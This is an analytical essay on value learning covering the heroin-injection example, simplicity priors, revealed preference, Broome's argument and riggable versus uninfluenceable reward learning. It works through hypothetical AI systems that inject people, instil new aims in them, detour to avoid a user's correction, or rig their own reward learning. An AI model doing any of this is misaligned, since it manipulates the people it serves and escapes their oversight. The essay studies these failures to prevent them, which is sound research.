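The exception in the heroin case is *explanatory* because the person's behaviour changes after the injection, and every compatible pair has to account for that change somewhere. The twisted reward puts it in the reward function, with a clause that amounts to "after an injection, value pleasure", and the forced planner puts it in the planner, with the clause "after an injection, choose heroin". Each clause has to specify the trigger and the new behaviour. In the general model, where the intervention turns the person into a maximiser of *R*ᵃ, the two clauses are almost identical. When the marker is yes, one makes *R*ᵃ the reward function and the other makes the planner maximise *R*ᵃ.

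We can make the same exchange for any flaw, provided the person can neither cause nor prevent the trigger. To move a flaw out of the planner, we write a reward function that, after the trigger, gives 1 for whatever the flawed planner would have done and 0 for anything else. To move an exception out of the reward function, we make the planner ignore the reward function after the trigger and do what the exception called for. Both conversions add a fixed number of lines, however complicated the behaviour is. We therefore can't use simplicity to decide whether the injection changed what this person wants or broke their control. If one program is a few bits shorter, the difference reflects the programming language and isn't evidence about the person.

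Behaviour also leaves part of an explanatory exception undetermined, because only the order of its values affects predictions. The simplest way to handle the bonus for locked evenings is to leave it out. But an exception that makes heroin the favourite after an injection has to give heroin some value, and "heroin 1, anything else 0" is about as short as "heroin 0, anything else −1". An evening without an injection is worth 1/2, so the injection serves the person's preferences under the first set of values and violates them under the second. Even if everyone agreed that the injected person really wants heroin, simplicity would not settle whether the injection wronged them.

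Nor is it enough to make the exception improbable. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that gives the twisted reward a small probability ε and the plain reward function *R* the rest. Intervening is then worth

ε × (the most anyone can get by *R*ᵃ) + (1 − ε) × (what a maximiser of *R*ᵃ gets by *R*).

In the heroin case, this comes to ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × 0 = ε, so the system injects only if ε is above 1/2. But the system chooses *R*ᵃ, and it can look for one that is easy to satisfy and lowers the value by *R* only slightly. Suppose it could give the person a single new aim, to hum while eating the feast, and that doing so is worth 1 by this aim. The person still gets the feast, worth 1/2 by *R*. Intervening is then worth ε + (1 − ε)/2, which is more than 1/2 for any ε above 0. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough reward makes up for a tiny probability.

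### How firm the simplicity result is

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the pair that most reasonably explains the woman's behaviour, and every other pair takes thousands of pages to describe. An object's complexity in two languages differs by at most the length of a program that translates between them, but that length has no upper limit. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to languages, including ordinary programming languages, in which basic steps such as finding a maximum or adding a minus sign are short. Nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general, but a language that favoured the sensible pair would need a description of that pair built into it, so its designer would already have to know what the woman wants.

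Another possibility is to penalise slow programs as well as long ones. This seems to count against the greedy pair, because its planner checks every available action, and the reward function runs the whole policy each time to see whether the action matches. With fifty actions, the policy runs fifty times. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures, one that adds the running time to the program length and one that adds the logarithm of the running time. The indifferent pair passes both, since it runs the policy once and ignores the reward function. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs pass only if the planner receives the reward function's source code. The planner can then detect that the code is a wrapper around the policy, extract the policy and run it once. If the planner receives only the reward function's values, it cannot do this, and a penalty on running time may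 exclude both pairs.

Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help. The indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function, and the greedy pair has one of the simplest planners. Some people have suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the two components should be about equally complex. That would exclude all three pairs, but not the mixtures, which can divide the complexity between the two components in any proportion.

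The weakest step is the claim that a reasonable pair is considerably *more* complex than the degenerate ones. The paper labels this Conjecture 9 and does not prove it. A proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", which would already solve most of the problem. The paper instead offers three informal arguments. First, human biases are intricate. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to fix the size of every such effect. Second, people disagree about what counts as a bias. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Third, nobody has found a simple method for getting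 from behaviour to preferences.

These are good reasons to think that a reasonable pair is complex, but the relevant comparison is with the policy, which is complex too. If people really do act by planning towards things they want, the shortest program for the policy might compute it from the reasonable pair. The degenerate pairs would then contain that program plus a few extra lines, and the reasonable pair would be the simplest of all. A similar worry applies to physics, where one could replace the laws of nature with a single law listing everything that happens, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless.

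The comparison with physics is only partly reassuring. Physicists mostly want predictions, and all the compatible pairs make the same predictions about the person, but a system that serves someone needs to know the reward function separately from the planner. Even if Conjecture 9 is false, the reasonable pair is simpler than the degenerate pairs by only a few lines, and simpler than its own negative by two minus signs. The neutrality between a changed want and a broken planner doesn't depend on the conjecture either. The truth of the conjecture determines whether a strong preference for simplicity would mislead a system or merely fail to guide it.

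Kolmogorov complexity is also impractical as a measure of simplicity, because no algorithm can compute it. *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) traces this to an old paradox about "the smallest number that cannot be defined in a dozen words". If a program could compute Kolmogorov complexity, a short program could find the first string whose complexity exceeds some huge number. That program would then be a short description of the string, which contradicts the string's high complexity. So no working system uses this measure. Practical learners instead use regularisation, which adds penalties that favour, for example, small weights in a neural network. Rohin Shah, who reposted Armstrong's argument in a series on value learning, noted that Armstrong's proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly carry over to regularisation,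 though he thought it suggested that regularisation would fail too.

Regularisation can penalise the two explanations differently. Suppose that engineers use a large network for the planner and a small one for the reward function. A change in behaviour is then easier to represent as a broken planner than as a new want, so the learner will tend to infer that the injected person has lost control. If the sizes are swapped, it will tend to infer that the person wants heroin. Either way, the conclusion depends on the engineers' choice of network sizes, which amounts to an assumption about what counts as a mistake.

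### What observers can learn when they know the planner

Most builders of such systems avoid the problem by fixing a planner in advance. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what behaviour reveals under the three usual choices. The first planner always picks a best action, the second, called Boltzmann-rational, picks better actions more often, and the third maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, as in the formula of Cao and colleagues. Behaviour from the first planner reveals which courses of action are best but usually not how the others compare. Behaviour from the two noisy planners reveals the whole ranking, so the learned reward function is safe to use as long as the environment stays exactly the same.

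The noisy planners still leave one number free for each situation, which is the gap that allowed a bonus for locked evenings. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that no better estimation method can close this gap, because the competing reward functions give the data exactly the same distribution. Researchers close it by convention, imposing one restriction for each situation, as Rawat and Rust explain. For instance, one could set the value of going without supper to 0 on every evening, whether the pantry is open or locked. The bonus then disappears, and locking the pantry becomes a violation. But this result comes from the convention, and the woman's behaviour would have been the same without it.

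Another ambiguity arises if rewards can depend on how an action turns out. Suppose the woman's soup burns half the time when she heats it. Soup might be worth 1 to her either way, or it might be worth 1,000 when it comes out well and −998 when it burns. Both average 1, so she behaves the same way in either case. Now the system repairs the stove slightly, and the soup burns 49 percent of the time. Heating soup is still worth 1 on the first account, but it is worth about 21 on average on the second. If the extreme values are swapped, so that burnt soup is worth 1,000 and good soup −998, the repair makes heating soup worth about −19.

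Skalse and Abate prove that this happens quite generally. After any change in how the environment works, however small, the reward functions that fit the old behaviour can disagree about what is best by as much as the paper's measure allows. The same is true if the person weighs the future differently from the system that uses the reward function. These are again worst cases, and a ban on extreme values would make them less severe. But they bear directly on violation because interventions change how the environment works, as locking the pantry changes what happens when the woman reaches for the door.

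The problem is harder for interventions that have not happened yet. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the identifiability results to general settings, including continuous ones, and finds that reward functions may also differ freely in circumstances that the person's behaviour never reaches. If no system has ever injected anyone, the data are compatible with any exception for injections. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer avoids this difficulty only because it knows the complete policy.

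Behaviour depends on what people want, what they believe and how much they care about the future. Rawat and Rust report that, without further restrictions, it determines none of these uniquely. Knowing one makes it easier to learn another, and in some settings the reward is obvious. A tennis player who is serving presumably gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so researchers can use the player's choices to study beliefs. Cases like this help researchers find out how people make mistakes, but they depend on everybody already agreeing on what the player wants.

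The problem remains when the person and the system respond to each other. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies how to learn one player's reward function in a game, assuming that players are at least approximately optimal. If we observe only one fixed pair of strategies, it can be impossible to recover the exact reward function, and in some cases even to find one that reproduces the player's best responses to new strategies.

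All of these results hold only if the assumed planner is correct, and no simple planner describes people exactly. Skalse and Abate therefore asked how wrong each assumption can be before the inference fails. An observer who assumes that the person always acts optimally must be exactly right. One who assumes Boltzmann rationality can still recover the full ranking if wrong about how noisy the person is, but not if wrong about anything else. To recover only the best courses of action, it is enough that the person picks the best action more often than any other in every situation.

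The heroin case fails this last condition if the person wants enjoyment, because after an injection they choose heroin more often than the feast. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality therefore infers the exception, just as one who assumes perfect rationality does.

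## When an exception belongs to what a person wants

If neither behaviour nor simplicity removes the exception for injections, engineers could forbid the system to infer any exceptions. It would then infer that the person wants the feast, or the heroin, whatever the system had done. But it would also get many ordinary preferences wrong, because people often care who does something and how.

### Four ordinary exceptions

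A chess player wants to win, but not if her opponent lets her. A patient wants nobody to know his diagnosis except his doctor. A writer wants no interruptions except in an emergency. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses expects his crew to obey him, but he also wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Before they sail past, he tells the crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to untie him.

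All four preferences have the same form as "wants no drugs, except when the system injects them".

| Preference | Exception | What a system might do if it ignored the exception |
|---|---|---|
| To win at chess | Her opponent lets her win | Lose to her on purpose |
| To keep a diagnosis secret | The listener is his doctor | Hide the diagnosis from his doctor |
| To have his orders obeyed | He can hear the Sirens | Untie him |
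| To work without interruption | There is an emergency | Let her go on writing while the house burns |
| To take no drugs | The system has injected them | Refuse to supply more heroin |

Ignoring the exception does harm in the first four rows but seems to help the person in the last. However, anyone who believed that the injected person really wanted heroin would count the refusal as a harm too. The table records most people's judgments without justifying them.

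The form of the exceptions doesn't explain the difference. An exception can depend on the system's own actions and still belong to what a person wants, as the chess player's does if her opponent is a computer. Such an exception can also excuse the system. The chess player's turns a win into a violation, but the other three are excuses, since telling the doctor, disobeying Ulysses and interrupting the writer would all be violations without them.

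Ulysses is the closest to the heroin case, because an outside influence makes him beg for something that would ruin him. Two exceptions could explain what he shouts at the mast. Either he wants the crew to obey him except while he hears the song, or he wants to live except while he hears the song, when he wants to reach the Sirens at any cost. The second exception has the form of a twisted reward. His earlier instructions are evidence against it, as the woman's payment was against the bonus for locked evenings, if he judges correctly beforehand what hearing the song will be worth to him. The person in the heroin case had no chance to give such instructions.

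### Describing options more finely

Economists encountered this problem long before value learning researchers did. They have often tried to judge from choices alone whether someone is consistent. One standard requirement, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that someone who has chosen x when y was available must not choose y on another occasion when x is available (*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*).

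In a well-known counterexample from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest sees one apple left in the basket and politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one. He chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second, which violates the axiom, but his behaviour is sensible. His choice depends on the menu because taking an apple deprives someone else only if it is the last one.

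In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. For example, an observer who doesn't know about table manners cannot tell the polite guest from a confused one.

The obvious fix is to describe the options in more detail. Taking the last apple and taking one of two are then different options, and the guest likes only the second. The twisted reward likewise distinguishes heroin after an injection from heroin without one. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, a suitable description of the options can make any apparently irrational preferences look rational, which makes the theory "effectively vacuous" as a standard.

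### Broome's argument

The philosopher John Broome turned this difficulty into an argument in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991) and in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). His target is a view that goes back to David Hume, on which no single preference is irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational. In particular, preferences must be *transitive*, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must not prefer C to A. Broome argues that nobody can consistently hold this moderate position. The argument runs roughly as follows, in the reconstruction by Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*:

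1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences go round in a circle, yet he seems reasonable.
3. We can remove the circle by splitting "home" in two. Maurice likes staying at home best when the alternative is Rome and least when the alternative is mountaineering, with Rome and mountaineering in between.
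4. The same trick removes any circle. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can claim that A instead of B and A instead of C are different things. If people may split outcomes as they like, transitivity rules nothing out.
5. There are two ways to limit this. We can treat outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, or we can allow every split but require people to be indifferent wherever nothing justifies a preference.
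6. Both limits make some single preferences irrational, which a Humean cannot accept.
7. A moderate Humean must therefore either allow every pattern of preferences or stop being a Humean.

Broome rejects the Humean view and accepts the limits. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) explains that Broome calls a difference that makes a preference rational a *justifier*, and that its status as a justifier depends on whether it affects how good the outcome is. Maurice has a justifier if staying at home really would be cowardly when he could go mountaineering.

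The four ordinary exceptions easily satisfy Broome's principle. It is rational to care, for example, whether an opponent played to win or whether the person who learns a diagnosis can treat it. The exception for injections fails if the system's intervention is only a label, like the marker in Armstrong and Mindermann's model, because a different label doesn't make heroin any better. But a real injection can leave someone in withdrawal, and heroin that relieves withdrawal differs in a way that matters from heroin that doesn't, so Broome's principle allows us to distinguish the two.

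This still doesn't make the injection acceptable. We can use the principle to decide which outcomes we may treat as different, but not whether an evening with the injection is better for the person than one without it. To settle that, we would need Broome's broader idea that some outcomes are better than others, whatever anyone prefers. Almost everyone would rank a feast above relief from a craving that the system caused, but our answer would then rest mostly on a judgment about what is good for the person.

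### What Broome's critics reply

For Filipović, the main difficulty is deciding which facts are justifiers. He changes the story so that Maurice, if he stayed at home, would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having turned down the real ones. It is unclear whether feeling silly justifies splitting "home" in two. Filipović compares Maurice with Herb, an investor who wants only a high return. Herb hates buying Fiat shares when the alternative is Volkswagen, hates buying Volkswagen shares when the alternative is Renault, and likes buying Fiat shares when the alternative is Renault. His preferences are also circular, and they look foolish. If Maurice's feeling counts as a justifier, Broome needs a reason why Herb's hatred doesn't, and he may end up having to list the feelings people are allowed to have. If it doesn't count, it is hard to see why Maurice should ignore something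 he cares about.

The philosopher James Dreier tried in 1996 to defend the moderate Humean without judging anyone's feelings. He would ask Maurice to imagine choosing between mountaineering and staying at home without cowardice, as he does when the alternative is Rome. Nobody could offer him this choice, because turning down mountaineering makes staying at home cowardly. If Maurice would stay at home in the imagined case, his preferences are transitive.

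Mamou objects that reasonable people can fail this test. Mauricette has the same circular preferences as Maurice, but she picks mountaineering over home because she loves skiing, and home over Rome because in Rome she would be homesick, knowing she could have stayed at home. Nothing suggests she would pick home over mountaineering in Dreier's imagined choice, yet her reasons seem as good as Maurice's. Filipović objects that foolish people can pass, since Herb may sincerely prefer Fiat-as-an-alternative-to-Renault over Volkswagen.

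Mamou replies to Broome by rejecting step 6. Decision theory starts from a description that supposedly contains everything the person cares about, and a separate theory must determine whether that description is right. A moderate Humean can therefore accept limits on how people describe their options. Maurice may treat home as one option or as two, but he can't claim that both descriptions capture exactly what matters to him. This may answer Broome's objection to the Humean, but a system trying to learn what someone cares about would need to know which description is right before it could apply decision theory.

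Filipović doubts that any limit will work as intended. A limit based on what the person finds relevant allows almost anything, and one imposed from outside needs a further theory of which concerns are reasonable. He suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that rules such as transitivity apply only in some domains. They might apply to an investor like Herb but not to someone choosing a holiday. Judgments about exceptions may also depend on the context, since losing on purpose insults a serious chess player but may delight a four-year-old.

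The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a framework by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that makes such limits explicit. The framework distinguishes properties of the option itself, properties of the option in its context, and properties of the context alone. One could then forbid preferences that depend on the context alone. This rule might exclude the exception for injections, but it could also exclude the writer's exception for emergencies.

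One could also accept that expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, rules nothing out, and use it only to organise a description of what people want and believe. This is enough to predict what they will buy. But a definition of violation has to classify some of the system's actions as violations, and it can't if every action fits the person's preferences under some description.

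### Wittgenstein and Kripke on following a rule

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a similar problem about rules in section 201 of his *Philosophical Investigations*. He wrote that if every course of action can be made to accord with a rule, it can also be made to conflict with it, and there would be "neither accord nor conflict". Likewise, if exceptions can make anything a system does satisfy a person's preferences, they can also make anything it does violate them, so it means nothing to say that the system gave the person what they wanted. Zalabardo (2003), in *Wittgenstein on Accord*, reads the passages on rules as being about how a state of mind can sort states of affairs into those that accord with it and those that conflict with it. Wanting something seems to sort them in this way.

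Saul Kripke made the problem famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic claims that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise, so the answer should have been 5. All the person's earlier sums fit both rules, because quus is addition with an exception that covers only numbers the person had never added.

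Kripke argues that knowing how a person would respond to every possible sum, including those they will never do, wouldn't be enough to answer the sceptic, because people are disposed to make mistakes too. A list of the answers someone would give doesn't show which of them are wrong. Even with someone's complete policy, Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has the same difficulty with the request for heroin.

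Kripke's solution, drawn from Wittgenstein, relies on other people. Nothing about the person alone determines what they mean by "plus", but others accept 125 and would correct 5. Most people would likewise reject the claim that the injected person wanted heroin. However, a community is a much better judge of sums than of wants. Everyone has to add in the same way, but a man who wants to spend his birthday alone is not mistaken just because his neighbours find it odd.

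*The Paradox in PU § 201* reports that Kripke's critics complain he considered only the first part of the section. Later in the section, Wittgenstein calls the paradox a misunderstanding. He writes that there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that it shows in what we call following the rule or going against it in actual cases. The writer's family can tell that a fire is an emergency and an amusing email isn't, without needing a theory of emergencies. Wittgenstein's account describes well how people recognise the injection as a wrong, but it offers little guidance to an engineer whose system does not share their practices.

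### Three tests

An engineer might therefore look for tests that genuine exceptions usually pass. One such test is whether the person could state the exception in advance. The patient would say that his doctor may know, and Ulysses gave his crew instructions beforehand, but hardly anyone would agree in advance to a secret injection of heroin.

But people can state an exception in advance without endorsing it. Someone might say, "If you inject me with heroin, I will want more." This has the same content as the twisted reward, but the speaker means it as a warning, and a system that took it as permission would reverse its meaning. People may also be unable to state some genuine exceptions. Sen's guest may never have thought of a rule about the last apple and may only notice that he doesn't want to take it when he reaches for it.

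Another test is whether the exception connects rationally with the person's other values. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that human values have such connections. We can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if we've never seen them near one, because scorpions threaten other things people value, such as their health. De Font-Reaulx uses these connections to predict preferences that people have never shown in their behaviour, but we might also use them to judge exceptions.

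In a simplified form, the proposal gives an outcome o the value

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is what o is worth in itself, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference that the person expects o to make through another outcome xᵢ. Suppose the patient values good health at 1 and bad health at 0, and dislikes telling anyone his diagnosis, which is worth −0.1 in itself. If telling his doctor raises his chance of good health from 0.5 to 0.9, its total value is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Telling a neighbour doesn't affect his health, so its value is −0.1. The same values therefore produce both the rule and the exception, and his intrinsic values need no special clause about doctors.

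We can treat the heroin case in the same way, counting only the effects of withdrawal. Suppose withdrawal is worth −1, an injection raises its probability from 0 to 0.8, and a second dose lowers it to 0.1. The second dose is then worth 0.7 to the injected person, so they have a real reason to ask for it. But the injection leaves them at −0.8 without a second dose and −0.1 with one, both worse than the 0 they started with. Their dislike of withdrawal explains both why they ask for heroin and why the injection was a violation.

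This calculation requires more than the reward functions that systems usually infer. De Font-Reaulx points out that a utility function can represent how much someone values a vaccination and how much they value not having the flu, but not that they want the vaccination *because* it prevents the flu. An exception can also connect with other values through a false belief. Someone who wrongly believes that the injection contains a vitamin will welcome it for the sake of their health. De Font-Reaulx gives a similar example of a person who values smoking only because they think it is nearly harmless, and leaves open whether a system should help them smoke.

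Reasons are also easy to invent. In another version of Filipović's story, Herb expects Italian car shares to do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. His preference is now connected to his wish for a high return, but the connection is ridiculous. If the system has also inferred the person's other values, it may have made mistakes that support the exception. But some genuine exceptions have no further reason behind them. A woman may let anyone use her desk but want nobody to open one drawer, even though it is empty.

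A third test is whether the exception makes no special mention of the system or its convenience. The patient's exception applies to any doctor who treats him, and the writer's to anyone who reports a fire. "No drugs, except when this system injects them" looks suspicious because it exempts only the system, which is also the only party that gains from the exception.

This test is easy to evade by changing the wording. "No drugs, except when someone injects them" doesn't mention the system, but it excuses the system just as well. The test also rejects exceptions that matter a great deal to people. A father who wants peace and quiet, except when his daughter wants to talk, is making an exception for one person's convenience. Someone might want nobody to wake her except her own home assistant, because she chose its voice and trusts it to let her sleep when it can.

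All three tests also rely on normative assumptions, for example about which statements give permission and which beliefs are mistaken. Even with those assumptions, the home assistant differs from the system that injects heroin partly in the history of the exception. The woman chose her assistant before it ever woke her, whereas the other person showed no wish for heroin until after the injection.

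## How a system can shape the preferences it learns, and how to prevent it

The example of humming over a feast showed that a system can gain from an intervention even when the exception that would excuse it is very unlikely. A system that is still learning can also act in ways that change what it learns.

### Acting on an exception that is probably false

Humming cost the person nothing by their original reward function, but a system can also gain from interventions that do have a cost. Suppose a person left alone gets 0.6 by the plain reward function *R*, and the system gives the twisted reward a probability ε of only 0.01. It finds a new aim that anyone can satisfy, such as tapping the table before each meal, and satisfying it is worth 1 by the twisted reward. The tapping lowers what the person gets by *R* from 0.6 to 0.599. By the formula in Armstrong and Mindermann, intervening is then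 worth

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.599 ≈ 0.603.

Leaving the person alone is worth 0.6 under either reward function. The system therefore instils the new aim, although it estimates a 99 percent chance that doing so leaves the person slightly worse off.

If the new aim lowers the score on *R* by c, intervening is better whenever ε is above c / (0.4 + c). For a loss of 0.001, that threshold is about 0.25%. An engineer who lowered ε to 0.001 would prevent the tapping, but the system could then look for an aim that lowers the score by less than about 0.0004. Searching can't leave the system worse off, because it could always instil *R* itself, which changes nothing for someone who already maximises *R* perfectly.

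If the person is less rational, the system doesn't need the exception, because turning them into a perfect maximiser of *R* raises their reward anyway. Smitha Milli and colleagues had argued that a robot that serves people well should not blindly obey them when they are irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result the darker side of that argument, since such a robot would take control away from irrational people.

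The tapping example depends on an assumption about scale, however. The person would tap the table just as reliably if tapping were worth 0 and not tapping were worth −1. Suppose the system divides its 1 percent equally between this version and the original one. Intervening is then worth 0.005 × 1 + 0.005 × 0 + 0.99 × 0.599, or about 0.598, so the system leaves the person alone. No new aim would change this unless it also improved the person's life as measured by *R*. In general, an intervention that barely worsens the person's life is worthwhile to the system only if it expects a satisfied new aim to be worth more than the 0.6 the person already gets.

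Engineers could therefore remove the incentive by giving a low value to every aim that a system instils. But behaviour doesn't show what such aims are worth, so the engineers would have to decide this themselves. The same rule would also penalise a music teacher who gives a child a lasting love of the piano.

### A robot that avoids its user

The system in Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix already knows everything the person would do. But most systems that interact with people learn while they act, which gives them another way to go wrong.

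An essay on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, describes a robot delivering a parcel. The robot assigns a 60 percent probability to the user wanting the parcel at home and 40 percent to the office. Its algorithm maximises the most likely reward function, so it heads for the user's home. On the way it could pass the restaurant where the user is having lunch, and the user would redirect it if necessary.

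Passing the restaurant is worth only 0.6 by the robot's current best guess, because there is a 40 percent chance that the user will send the parcel to the "wrong" place. Going another way guarantees a home delivery, which is worth 1. The robot will therefore accept any detour with a penalty of less than 0.4 to avoid its user.

The essay proposes two remedies. One is to have the robot learn preferences about its own conduct as well as about parcels, since the user would obviously object to being avoided. The other is to give it the fixed goal of satisfying whatever preferences all its evidence supports, including evidence it has yet to collect. Under that goal, passing the restaurant is worth 1 and the detour 0.6, so the robot seeks out the user.

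The fixed goal works well if the user's answer merely reveals what they want. But suppose the office is further away than the user's home and the robot loses reward for using energy. If its goal is to deliver the parcel wherever the user says, it earns more reward by getting the user to say "home".

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when an agent can gain by steering what it learns. They treat a learning process as a rule ρ that gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ) after every complete history h, meaning everything the agent has done and observed. The agent's score is what it earns by the reward function it ends up with. If σ again stands for everything the agent does, its expected score is

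Σ_h P(h | σ) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h).

An agent can raise this score by doing its task well, or by ending up with a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

The paper's main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The banker's reward function, R_B, assigns 10 to becoming a banker, and the doctor's, R_D, assigns 1 to becoming a doctor. The three properties the paper defines depend on what the child believes about the parents.

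A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's choices affect which reward function it will learn on average. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child then chooses the career by choosing which parent to ask, and asking the mother leads to a reward of 10 instead of 1. Even if asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions, the child will still ask her, because 9 is more than 1. Yet asking her is worse under R_B, which gives 9 instead of 10, and under R_D, which gives 0 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss under every reward function it might learn, but that any riggable process leads to such a loss under some relabelling of its reward functions.

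A process is *unriggable* if the reward function the agent learns is, on average, the same whatever the agent does. This holds if the child thinks each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The average is then ½R_B + ½R_D whichever parent the child asks. But if the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask still determines whether the child becomes a banker or a doctor.

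A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't change. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives each reward function a probability in each possible world μ, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h).

The agent's actions can affect what it finds out about the world, and therefore P(μ | h), but they cannot affect η or which world it is in. If the parents always agree, the child's learning is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals which career is right.

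Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent should earn 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the two reward functions, so that it earns 1 if its opponent wins. With or without the swap, it has an even chance of ending up with white's reward function, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

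Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse, which is less reassuring than it sounds. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that has the same average reward function after every history, provided that the set of possible worlds is large enough. The two processes lead to the same best behaviour. For the child with two independent parents, the matching rule η gives these reward functions:

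| Mother's answer | Father's answer | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Banker | Banker | 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D |
| Banker | Doctor | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D |
| Doctor | Banker | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D |
| Doctor | Doctor | 3/2 R_D − 1/2 R_B |

If the mother says "banker", either of the top two rows could be true, and their average is R_B, as it should be. But nobody had these reward functions in mind, and when both parents recommend banking, the rule even penalises success in medicine. The theorem shows that we can always redescribe influenceable learning of this kind as discovering a fixed but peculiar reward function, much as we can use a twisted reward to redescribe a planner's faults as peculiar wants.

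### Learning what the agent would have been told

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximise the reward function written in an envelope. The agent can't influence a function written an hour ago, but if the person will write it in an hour, the agent can take the pen and write its own. The agent again has no influence if the instruction refers to what the person *would have written* in an hour had nobody switched the agent on. It could still put its own note in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from the note about what the person would otherwise have written.

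To apply this idea in general, designers choose a default course of action σ₀. In each possible world, the right reward function is then whatever the original process would have learned if the agent had followed the default:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | σ₀, μ) P(R | h, ρ).

In the chess example, the default could be to leave the reward functions alone. Swapping them would then gain the agent nothing, because its goal depends on how the coin would have landed without the swap.

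To compare the approaches, Armstrong and colleagues simulated the child as an agent on a small grid. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Money to the north is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope to the south is worth 1 to a doctor. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Until it asks a parent, an agent gives each career a probability of one half. The counterfactual agent's default is to walk to the mother, so her answer counts as correct.

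| What the parents say | Type of process | Ordinary agent, by its own estimate | Ordinary agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Either answer, but always the same | Uninfluenceable | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

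In the first two rows, the agent knows in advance what its parents will say. In the first row, the ordinary agent still walks to the mother, because R_B becomes certain only when it hears her say "banker". The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. In the second row, the ordinary agent avoids both parents and takes the money, because it still estimates a 50% chance that it should be a banker. In the third row, the ordinary agent asks the father because he is nearer, and it collects the wrong object whenever the parents disagree.

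The experiments illustrate how influenceable learning fails, but they don't independently test the remedy. The mother's answer is stipulated to be correct, and the counterfactual agent learns that same answer. If the default had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been correct. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge other limits too. A learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. They would also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely.

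### Why the exception survives

Uninfluenceable learning would stop a system from forging evidence about what someone wants, but not from injecting them with heroin. Suppose the rule η assigns the person the twisted reward function in every possible world. The learning is then uninfluenceable, because nothing the system does can change which reward function it learns. But the system still injects the person, because the twisted reward function ranks the injection above leaving them alone. The injection changes which part of the reward function applies, not the function itself.

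The same is true of the system that made someone tap the table. We can write its exception as a single fixed reward function that equals *R* if the system has left the person alone and otherwise equals the reward it has instilled. The system gives this function a probability of 1 percent whatever it does, so it isn't influencing its own learning, but it still intervenes to get 0.603 instead of 0.6.

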